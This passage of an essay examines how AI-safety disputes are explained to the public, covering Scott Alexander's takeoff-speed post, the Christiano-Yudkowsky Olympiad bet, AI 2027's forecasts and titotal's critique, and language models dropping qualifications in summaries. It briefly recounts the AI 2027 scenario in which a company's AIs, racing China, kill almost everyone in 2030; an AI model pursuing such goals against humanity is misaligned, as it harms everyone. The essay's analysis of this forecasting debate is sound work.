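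This commenter started from Cotra's model of how much computing power transformative AI will need, and thought that amount might be within reach in less than ten years. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Christiano's view implies that the world economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. Growth should probably have begun to speed up by the time of the debate, but it hadn't. Short timelines are therefore hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff, and anyone who held both beliefs has to give up some of one or the other. By the commenter's account, Cotra and Christiano mostly gave up short timelines, while the commenter mostly gave up the slow takeoff.

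That is a crux, because someone who changed their mind about timelines would have to reconsider takeoff. Alexander's post leaves it out, and readers could not guess it from the 1-to-9 scale. The commenter also thought it was a mistake to measure takeoff by economic output, since people might lose the ability to influence AI before output accelerated at all.

In a well-known aside in the post, Alexander asks whether he has mentioned that Cotra and Christiano are married. This can lead readers to attribute the couple's shared view to their shared household. The marriage is also relevant, because a reader who counts them as two independent experts for gradual progress is overcounting. But Alexander makes a joke of it and doesn't explain how readers should take it into account. The first half of the same sentence is more useful, where Alexander notes that Yudkowsky was having the same argument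 with both of them.

### Other voices in the post

After presenting the two principals, Alexander gives a long section to people who commented on their debate, so the charge that he reduces everything to two sides is too strong. Matthew Barnett points out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a test of text prediction. Gwern replies that such a trend isn't a law of nature, because each method improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and overall progress continues only if somebody finds the next method before the last one stops improving.

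Alexander explains Gwern's point well with the example of the technology industry, where personal computers, smartphones and cryptocurrency each had a period of rapid growth while total profits (he imagines) rose at a steady rate. He then calls the point "not entirely related" because Christiano's position "still stands." Telling the dispute as a contest does flatten something here, because Alexander treats the point as a failed objection to Christiano. Gwern's observation gives a reason a trend might stop, so it matters to anyone who extrapolates one, even if it helps neither side.

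However, the same section contains the closest thing in the post to a crux. Yudkowsky asks what it means to be a gradualist about the abilities people care about, when nobody knows how those abilities relate to the smooth trends. He calls the argument a shell game, in which somebody points to one smooth line and then expects smoothness elsewhere. Christiano answers that this is "totally bogus," because he is willing to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark Yudkowsky names. So besides who won, the reader learns from each man's own words that they disagree about whether a smooth measure exists for the things that matter.

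Alexander also looks for the crux in the live conversation. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent some time discussing a world in which investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Yudkowsky kept bringing up sudden advances such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Christiano kept answering that too few people had been working on such problems to fill in the intermediate steps. Christiano expected far fewer surprises with trillions in funding. Yudkowsky doubted that the money would come, because he expected regulation to keep profitable uses of AI off the market. Alexander concludes that this "doesn't seem to be the crux," which is the kind of judgment a distiller of disputes should make.

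He ends with Raemon, a commenter who thinks a gradual takeoff may be more frightening than a sudden one, because the world could change several times before anyone can carry out a plan, and dull, badly controlled systems might kill everyone before a superintelligence could. This is an odd way to end an account of a contest, since it gives the reader little reason to care who won.

### The Olympiad bet

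Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found something to bet on. Alexander writes that Yudkowsky thought it "a little bit more likely" than Christiano did that an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly competition for school students, "before 2025." Alexander advised readers to shift their views a little towards Yudkowsky's if that happened.

In the actual bet, described in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the competition would win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The last of those competitions took place in July 2025, so Alexander's wording left out a year.

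The year turned out to matter. In July 2024 AI reached the silver-medal standard, which Christiano had said in advance would earn Yudkowsky no credit. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records that a year later an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that Google's AI did so too. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter under the original bet reported that Christiano had confirmed it. Someone who knew the bet only from ACX would have concluded at the end of 2024 that Christiano had won.

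The wrong date is a slip that any writer could make, with or without a contest. The phrase "a little bit more likely" is a matter of judgment. The gap was only about eight percentage points, but Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, and the scoring they had in mind depends on ratios. Each forecaster earns credit according to how much probability he gave to what happened. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky had given it 16 and Christiano 8, a ratio of

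16 / 8 = 2

or one bit of credit, since a bit is one doubling. If AI didn't win, the ratio would be

92 / 84 ≈ 1.1

in Christiano's favor, worth about an eighth of a bit. Christiano stood to gain very little by being right. What made him uneasy, though, was a commenter's remark that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the more contrarian view.

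Christiano had also written down how he would change his mind if he lost. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 might go from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Although those are sizable changes, he thought the bet was weak evidence about the central disagreement. He expects progress to be smooth in areas where many people compete, and few people had been working on proving theorems by machine. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be little reason to doubt extrapolating trends elsewhere.

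By 2025 that excuse was weaker, because OpenAI described its model as general-purpose and not built for the Olympiad, so the success came from the most crowded part of AI. Yet OpenAI's account makes the result look fairly gradual. Its researchers listed four mathematical tests that AI had mastered in turn, which take top human contestants about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem. Christiano could call this a steady trend, with each step ten times the last. Yudkowsky could reply that hardly anyone had plotted this trend beforehand, and that he had always said progress would look smooth in hindsight to people who knew what to graph. Both men can therefore fit the result into their original views, even though the bet has a winner.

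Christiano had separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number six, in one of the four Olympiads. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* notes that OpenAI's model couldn't solve problem six in 2025. Christiano had said that a gold medal without the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction as solving them, but by less. A reader who learns only that Yudkowsky won misses this distinction too.

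In the comments under the bet, one person wrote after the Olympiad gold medals that they had "lost track" of which models of the world had led to the disagreement. If people who followed the argument closely had forgotten the crux by the time of the result, readers of a summary can't have done much better. Alexander had told readers in 2022 that he hadn't followed the many branches of comments that would connect the Olympiad to takeoff speed.

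### The same disagreement arranged by topic

McDougall's contest entry is a useful comparison because it sorts another of the MIRI conversations by subject. Several other researchers joined Yudkowsky and Christiano in this one to discuss what the past can teach people about sudden progress. McDougall divides the material into the history of technology, startups and markets, and differences in people's abilities.

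| Subject | Evidence that big jumps happen | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| History of technology | A survey of 38 trends found ten large, well-documented jumps | The surveyors had looked for trends likely to contain jumps; AI may have no equivalent of the new physics behind nuclear weapons |
| Startups and markets | Some founders succeed repeatedly, as if they knew valuable things that everyone else had missed | Such secrets become rarer as more people compete, and many startups with grand plans fail |
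| People's abilities | Steve Jobs could not find a successor of his own quality, though human brains are much alike | Differences between people may reveal little about how AI will progress |

On each subject here, the participants argue first about the evidence and then about whether it has anything to do with AI, a pattern that is hard to see in Alexander's version. Christiano can accept that Jobs was irreplaceable and still deny that anyone should generalize from that kind of case. McDougall concludes that the two sides disagree about the nature of intelligence, and that neither could put its intuitions into words very well.

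The historical part best shows what the arrangement can do. One reader had estimated how often technologies make a sudden jump and got 24%. Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, because the field was already 60 years old, so people may already have made the easiest discoveries, and because a jump right around human level is a more specific prediction than a jump somewhere. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had argued that what people find impressive has no bearing on physics, and that anyone estimating the power of the first nuclear weapon should have studied nuclear physics instead of steam engines. Shah answered that nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump. He saw no such reason for AI, and said that something like this was close to a crux for him. So the reader learns that Shah would change his mind if given a good argument that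 general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

If the dispute had been told as a contest between Christiano and Yudkowsky, Shah and Bensinger would probably have appeared only as their supporters, if at all. An account arranged by topic can present the exchange between Shah and Bensinger as a discussion in its own right.

But arranging the dispute by topic also has a drawback. Nate Soares remarked at the end of the conversation that people had trouble operating each other's models. Yudkowsky's side couldn't use the gradualist view without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs, and Christiano's side couldn't use the view that secrets exist without making bad predictions about startups that sell physical products. To operate somebody's model, a reader needs all of it in one place, which Alexander's format provides. A reader of his post can make a decent guess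 at what Christiano would say about a new invention, which is harder when Christiano's opinions are spread over three headings.

McDougall also relies on the contest between people. He borrows Alexander's account of the two positions and later refers to the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse." His other labels, gradualism and catastrophism, are impersonal, but he still treats them as opposite ends of one spectrum, so removing the names would not make the account less two-sided.

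Another reader of the logs described the disagreement without names or a spectrum. In this reader's view, people usually group cases together because the cases share a constraint, and they should ask how tight that constraint is. Here the constraint is competition. If competitors seize nearly every available gain, AI developers will have used up the easy improvements long before human-level AI, and progress will be gradual. If they leave large gains unclaimed, somebody may find one and pull far ahead. Financial markets suggest a tight constraint, but Yudkowsky had written a book arguing that the constraint is much looser in many other institutions. Readers can learn from this four- or five-sentence explanation what evidence to look for, so it's a pity that it appeared in a comment.

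### Recurring characters

Alexander didn't invent the habit of arguing in terms of Yudkowsky and Christiano. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone, and Christiano replied with a list of points of agreement and disagreement. A mathematics student moving into alignment then said they had privately written their own list of disagreements and were pleased that it overlapped with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private.

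A commenter replied angrily before the student did, writing that when someone of Yudkowsky's standing tells everyone that their ideas are worthless, nearly all of them conclude that they should keep quiet, "maybe everybody except recurring characters like Paul Christiano." The student's own answer was milder. They hadn't written a proper post mainly because turning their private notes into one would have taken a lot of work. The next reason was that they were unknown in the field and feared looking like a self-important newcomer. They had also expected, correctly, that someone more established would write a better reply.

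Nobody in the thread mentioned ACX, and effort came first on the student's list, so it would be a mistake to blame this on blog posts about contests. Still, the episode shows what a field loses when it leaves its disagreements to a few prominent people. One item on the student's list was a disagreement with both Yudkowsky and Christiano, who each expected AI to become much more capable before alignment failures got in the way. The student thought companies might have to solve some alignment problems just to sell their products, since nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. Retelling the argument as Yudkowsky against Christiano leaves out this third view.

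An alignment researcher in the same thread recommended treating Yudkowsky as a source of claims, some interesting and even true, and checking each one without worrying about what he thinks of the person checking. This is also good advice for people reading about a dispute told as a contest. A skeptic replied that people do care about status, and that advice that ignores this won't change how they behave.

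Soares, who had moderated some of the MIRI conversations, lost interest in the exercise and in 2023 published a post titled *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me*. If the participants couldn't settle much in months of talking, we shouldn't expect an explainer to, but an explainer can report where they got stuck.

### Cowen's complaints

In March 2023 Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as radical as AI, any more than people could foresee those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen.

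Alexander quotes Cowen at length, which makes the reply look scrupulous. But between the passages on unpredictability and existential risk he inserts his own words, "Therefore, it'll be fine," which make the argument a fallacy. He then says he can't work out the strongest version of Cowen's case and guesses at three. Perhaps inventions have rarely killed everyone, so the chance is low. Perhaps extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Or perhaps people should ignore any danger that nobody has proved. He refutes all three with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The refutations are good, particularly the point that, by the second argument, someone could halve the risk just by thinking up another hundred harmless outcomes.

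In *Thursday assorted links*, Cowen (2023) called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote." He said that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI was happening anyway, and his argument about competition with China. He also said that Alexander hadn't engaged with historical reasoning or with *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty too deep to put a probability on. He thought people couldn't do much more for safety until they had seen more of the progress in AI.

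Cowen has a fair case on several of these. Alexander says nothing about China, and although he quotes Cowen's remark that society has "already taken the plunge," he answers it with a joke about how good America is at strangling innovation. Whether anyone could stop AI is a different question from whether it is dangerous, and a reader of Alexander's post would barely know that Cowen had raised it. But most of the arguments Alexander left out are reasons to go ahead despite a risk, and they don't supply the estimate of that risk he was asking for.

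The crux is probably somewhere in that last request. Alexander thinks that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, and that anyone with a different number must argue for it. He had put the chance of extinction at 33% and wanted to know Cowen's figure. But somebody who believes in Knightian uncertainty denies that there has to be a figure. A contributor to *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* read Cowen's post this way, as a disagreement about how much Knightian uncertainty is justified. The contributor wished they had thought of this during their own conversations with Yudkowsky, which had been sidetracked into the philosophy of science. They said they would have spent more time being curious and less being annoyed by his overconfidence.

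Alexander came close to the same point. He wrote that forming a belief takes work, and that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. But he put it as an accusation, suggesting that Cowen might want to "launder his bad argument" through a vague phrase. This turned a disagreement about whether probabilities apply into a question about Cowen's motives. It is a much clearer case of flattening than anything in the takeoff post, even though Alexander had given the argument an impersonal name.

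Alexander answered the complaint. In *Open Thread 270* he told readers that Cowen had responded and that he had replied. He added that they were partly arguing about whether he had misunderstood Cowen to begin with, and pointed readers back to the original so they could reread it.

The two fell out again in 2025, over foreign aid and charities' overhead costs. In *Scott Alexander replies*, Cowen (2025) proposed that someone who hasn't read most of what a person has written on a subject should write about "aid and overhead," not about "Tyler Cowen on aid and overhead." He compared Alexander's method to a ventriloquist's act, in which Alexander invented a dialogue, put Cowen in it and then got angry at what Cowen seemed to think. He also objected to quotations Alexander had made up for him, about visiting 570 countries and reading 800 million books. No reader would have thought these were real,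 but Cowen's better point was that Alexander used them in place of evidence of how Cowen argues, since he neither quoted nor linked to the polite post he was complaining about.

Cowen admitted that the sentence that started the quarrel wasn't clear enough on its own. That weakens his rule a little, because a writer who publishes an unclear sentence can expect people to respond to that sentence. But the rule would have helped with the takeoff post, where Alexander guesses at replies for both men. He labels most of those guesses, and he had talked to Christiano. With Cowen he was guessing, though he could have found answers to some of his questions in Cowen's published work.

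Alexander (2026) published *My AI Opinions* in June 2026, after what he called a minor spat over someone misinterpreting his own beliefs. The post lists his views in one place so that he can refer people to them.

### What names are good for

Much of the material Alexander worked from was already a contest, and Christiano even put his opponent's first name in the title of their bet. Leaving the people out would make the dispute look tidier than it was and hide that Christiano and his opponent often failed to understand each other.

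Names also make mistakes easier to find. Anyone who opens the transcript can catch Alexander's mistake about Christiano and Codex. If he had credited the view to "gradualists" instead, the error would have been harder to catch, because some gradualist probably did hold it. Similarly, in a later LessWrong dialogue, a participant said that half a dozen named people had wasted effort on a particular fear about language models. A reader objected that these people had mostly worried about a different kind of training, and quoted one of them. Another reader defended the participant by quoting Alexander. The first reader admitted that Alexander's words could be read that way, but not that the others had held the view. They made more progress in a few comments than they could have by arguing about what "the community" believes.

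Conflict plausibly also draws readers, though the evidence for this is thin. Alexander's post led McDougall to the MIRI conversations, but nobody knows how many people would have read it under a more neutral title, such as "Some considerations on takeoff speeds."

In *When science becomes too easy*, published in 2017, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople real articles about science, some written for the public and others for experts. People agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and felt more confident in their own judgment of them. An easy post that ends by naming a winner may therefore make readers readier to pick one themselves, but this concern applies to all successful distillation. A version of the takeoff debate arranged by topic and written just as clearly should have the same effect. Scharrer's articles also explained scientific findings, while Alexander shows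 readers that two well-informed people disagree and tells them when he is confused, both of which might make them more cautious.

Research on political news comes closer to the contest format. In experiments for *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997), Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson gave some people news written around the issues and others news written around strategy, meaning who was ahead and what each side was doing to win. The strategic version made people more cynical about politics by drawing their attention to motives. Alexander mostly avoids doing this in the takeoff post, where he calls both men very smart and says they are trying their hardest not to argue by analogy. The finding applies better to his reply to Cowen.

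Neither experiment measured whether readers could find a crux. To test this, researchers would need to write two versions of one dispute with the same quotations, one arranged by speaker and the other by subject, and then ask readers what evidence would change each side's mind. Alexander's and McDougall's posts can't be used for this, because they explain different conversations and McDougall had read Alexander's first.

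## A writer inside the research team: Scott Alexander and AI 2027

When Alexander wrote about Christiano and Cowen, he had to guess at some of the answers. For *AI 2027*, a scenario published on April 3, 2025, he wrote alongside the researchers whose ideas he was explaining, much as Wentworth's adjunct distiller would. The scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company automates its own research and builds AI far more capable than any human. It has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing China, and its AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and just manages to keep its AIs on humanity's side.

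The team's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. He was known for a 2021 blog post that predicted the next five years of AI, and many of its predictions had come true.

### Who did what

In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland told Filan (2026) that he had written the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had surveyed the alignment field with Lifland in 2022, joined about six months later. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the plot, and all three worked on the content. Near the end, Lifland concentrated on forecasting when AI would reach each milestone, and Larsen did a lot of the drafting. Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote a few drafts, including the final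 one, to make them more engaging. Lifland thought this probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

Alexander's own account is similar. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he says he had volunteered part-time since October, doing "some writing and publicity work," and takes no credit for the forecast or most of the writing. On the podcast that launched the scenario, he compares himself to a concerned Hollywood actor sitting beside an aid expert. The scenario's website lists him second of five authors and credits him with "the fun parts of the story."

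The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and received comments from more than 100 people, a level of checking that an independent distiller rarely gets. One commenter was the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who says in *AI 2027 Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott* that he played the war game and sent minor notes on the website before it was published.

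### From a forecast to a sentence

The key event in the story is the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. A technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when this will happen. One of its models extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The other starts from the date when AI masters a set of research-engineering tests and adds time for the abilities the tests leave out. Each forecaster then adjusts for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed. The table gives each median forecast, with the range the forecaster thought 80% likely to contain the date.

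| April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in task length | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Tests plus missing abilities | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The story has a single plot, so it gives the superhuman coder one arrival date, March 2027. In Alexander's summary on ACX, coding agents set off an explosion of progress that "plows through the human level sometime in mid-2027." The forecasters' three overall medians are later (2028, 2030 and 2033), and two of the three ranges extend past 2050. Alexander's summary also leaves out a disagreement among the forecasters, which Schwarz explains on behalf of FutureSearch in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*.

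The team chose the 2027 date before it had a timelines model, so Alexander was not simplifying a model's output. Lifland told Filan that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The timelines model came late in the project and mostly explained the team's reasoning. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but the story kept its original date, partly because moving a month-by-month story back a year would have taken a lot of work. Alexander told readers that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and that "it would be annoying to change."

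The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 12% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the event has a 68% chance of happening after 2027.

At the launch, Alexander said on Astral Codex Ten that his own median was later too, and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario." The scenario's front page calls it the authors' "best guess." The note there explaining that 2027 was the most likely year, not the median, dates from November 2025. Alexander's blog readers therefore got a clearer warning than people who went straight to the story.

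### The criticism

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the launch interview, according to the project's own figures, which appear in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The pseudonymous titotal, a computational physicist, had been happy to wait for the predictions to fail, but read the model's code because the scenario kept spreading.

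The most serious objection concerns the model that extends the trend in task length. It uses measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of a model's *time horizon*, meaning how long a task can take skilled humans before the AI's success rate drops below a chosen level. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes at 80% success, and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645, and so on, and the sum of the whole endless series is

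4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting point. As titotal put it, even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and a superhuman coder required a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still reach that threshold before the end of 2029.

The curve also makes the forecasters' other judgments matter less. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half, or about 250 working hours, while Lifland thought it would need ten years, or about 20,000. Leaving out the model's other adjustments, the two curves give these waits:

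| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | About 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20,000 hours | About 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Making the requirement 80 times harder adds 28 months on the ordinary curve but only 8 on the other. The result therefore depends heavily on the 10%, which the original model treated as exactly known.

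The supplement's arguments for the curve were thin. It argued that METR's trend had sped up recently, though on few data points, and that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one day to two. Lifland later gave Filan a better argument, that an AI that beats the best humans at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must eventually become infinite. But this doesn't establish when, and Lifland admitted that the shape of the curve is very hard to set. titotal drew two curves that fit METR's data about equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one and only a few months on the other.

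The code also had a bug, which Lifland and Jurkovic explain in a note added in December 2025. It overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, the speed-up halfway there should have been 1.87 times, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the model's median about nine months too early.

### The reply and the revisions

Lifland answered for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better forecast. Lifland first wrote that the criticism would not move their overall median significantly, then edited the reply to say it might. Zvi praised the critique for its quality and effort in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

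Even if AI 2027 was the best forecast available, it could still have been poor evidence for any particular year. The supplement reasonably gave wide ranges for that reason, but the story could not include them.

Lifland had already revised the models in May 2025, moving his two model medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The team then built a new model, and its forecasts changed several times.

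| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for general AI is 2028; Lifland's is about 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is 2030; Lifland's is 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts get slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 |

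AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. This is a lower milestone than the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*. The bar for a superhuman AI researcher is higher, because a company would have to prefer AIs alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

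The story's detail helped the team check its forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had come to see "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Titotal's critics and defenders had argued for a year over two of these weaknesses: nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or how sharply the trend would curve. The three forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers. Lifland also noted in the update that he had been right to distrust the original model, which had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. He had chosen 2030 instead.

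The newest revision, from November 10, 2026, returned to 2027, the year in the title. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

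This makes the story's date look much better than it did a year earlier, but it is little evidence that the models are accurate. Less than three months before, even the fastest version of the new model gave a chance of under 4% for such a speed-up by November. It doesn't support the 2025 model either, because Kokotajlo had chosen the date before that model existed.

### Model faults and storytelling faults

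The 10% figure and the bug were faults in the model and would have been there without Alexander. The choice of a single early date was a fault in how the story was told, though some of that fault is inherent in writing a scenario. Lifland gave Filan the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 52% chance that it will happen within two years. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will therefore include too few surprises, but any particular surprise the writer adds will almost certainly be the wrong one. The team thought there was only about a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would end up with the goals they have in the story. It added the hopeful ending partly so that readers wouldn't think it was too sure of the other one.

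A graph in the margin of the story is harder to excuse. It showed METR's measurements with a curve rising to a superhuman coder in early 2027. titotal found that no version of the model had produced the curve, though it looked like the model's output. The caption on one version of the graph said each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and after comparing it with real runs of the model, he agreed that it was unrepresentative. By then Alexander had shared a version of the graph on ACX as AI 2027's prediction. He had also posted a graph labeled with the wrong success rate, which he corrected when titotal pointed it out.

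Few readers could have told these faults apart. The supplement contained almost no equations, so titotal had to work out the curve from a verbal description and about 300 lines of code. Even titotal described the story as "penned by Scott Alexander," which gives Alexander more credit than he or his colleagues do. When the team launched its new model, journalists reported Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's, although Lifland's name was right beside the graphs.

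A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* defended the presentation, while admitting to being biased after involvement in many of the choices. The commenter thought very few works that accessible had tried as hard to be persuasive only if their claims were true. The published code and the $500 support this, but the graph doesn't, because it would have looked just as convincing if the model had been wrong.

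Alexander had also hoped people would disagree in detail. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes him as saying the team wanted something concrete enough for people to call it "totally wrong" and write their own version. Lunt wrote one, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives appeared, given how many people had read AI 2027.

### Access and distance

Working inside the team, Alexander could ask people what they meant, and they could correct him before anyone else read the result. He had lacked this with Christiano and Cowen. A co-author would probably have caught his mistake about what Christiano thought of Codex. The arrangement also saved the researchers time, as Wentworth had hoped, because Lifland could work on the forecasts while someone else improved the prose.

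Once Alexander joined the team, ACX's readers no longer had him as an independent judge of its arguments. In the takeoff post, he said where an argument confused him and which side he found more convincing. In AI 2027 he was trying to "absorb their worldview on a level deep enough to do it justice," and he called his colleagues some of the smartest people he knew. A writer on the team can ask about anything that confuses him, but readers never learn that it was confusing. He is also badly placed to tell the public that a curve reaches infinity whatever number goes into it. Alexander might not have noticed this from outside either, since few people read the code. He did keep some distance, telling readers on his own blog that his median was later than the story's.

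A writer can get some of this access without joining the team. Lifland answered titotal's questions and checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, though he disagreed with much of it. Alexander had similarly talked to Christiano before writing about takeoff speeds. But titotal was working in spare time on a scenario that was already published, and the critique came out more than two months after it, when most of that first million visitors had already read the site.

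## Explanations written by AI models

In 2022 a reader of Wentworth's call on the EA Forum asked when large language models would be able to distill writing, especially LessWrong's early essays. Someone suggested training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on forum posts and letting it try. They expected the results to be mostly entertaining, and thought people could at least learn from bad ones to recognize vacuous AI-written ideas.

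As of late 2026, AI models can summarize a single paper well, though many of them drop its qualifications. There is much less evidence on whether they can do other parts of a distiller's job, such as finding the intuitive story behind an idea or a new example that makes it clear. Distillers also judge which research ideas are worth pursuing, and in one test on AI safety proposals, the best model did this barely better than chance.

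### Dropped qualifications

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: turning a result about certain patients into a statement about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. In one trial, for example, a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option."

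Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this kind. The models' summaries of them contained more, and asking for accuracy often made things worse:

| Model | Plain request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Claude was the exception, and across the whole set of abstracts its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

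Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as nearly five times more likely, but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries made a broad claim, the odds would be 30 to 70, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give a probability of about 68%. That is a little over twice as high, which is still a large difference. The experts were writing for other doctors, so a university press office might have done worse. The comparison did not include Claude.

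The measure also depends on grammar, such as the use of the present tense. Using the present tense doesn't make doctors wrong when they say that statins reduce cardiovascular events. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original had made each broad claim, not whether the evidence justified it. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), found that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek interpreted unquantified statements like the one about statins as more general than laypeople or scientists did. A claim could therefore become even broader when one model summarizes another's summary.

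In alignment theory, a qualification is sometimes the most important part of a result. For example, the umbrella seller in Wentworth's decision result acts *as if* updating on the evidence, possibly with strange beliefs about the weather. A summary saying that efficient agents form accurate beliefs would be false, even though it would be shorter and easier to remember.

### Newer models

The models in that comparison are old now, and newer ones do well on questions about a single paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) assessed 75 answers each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about cancer research papers, and found no inventions or distortions. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than the three other models in the study, which matters because Alexander's worst fault in the takeoff post was also an omission. *Faithful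 by Design* (2026) was less encouraging. It found that unsupported claims were the main fault in summaries of clinical trials by three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, though only one person did the scoring, on 51 pairs.

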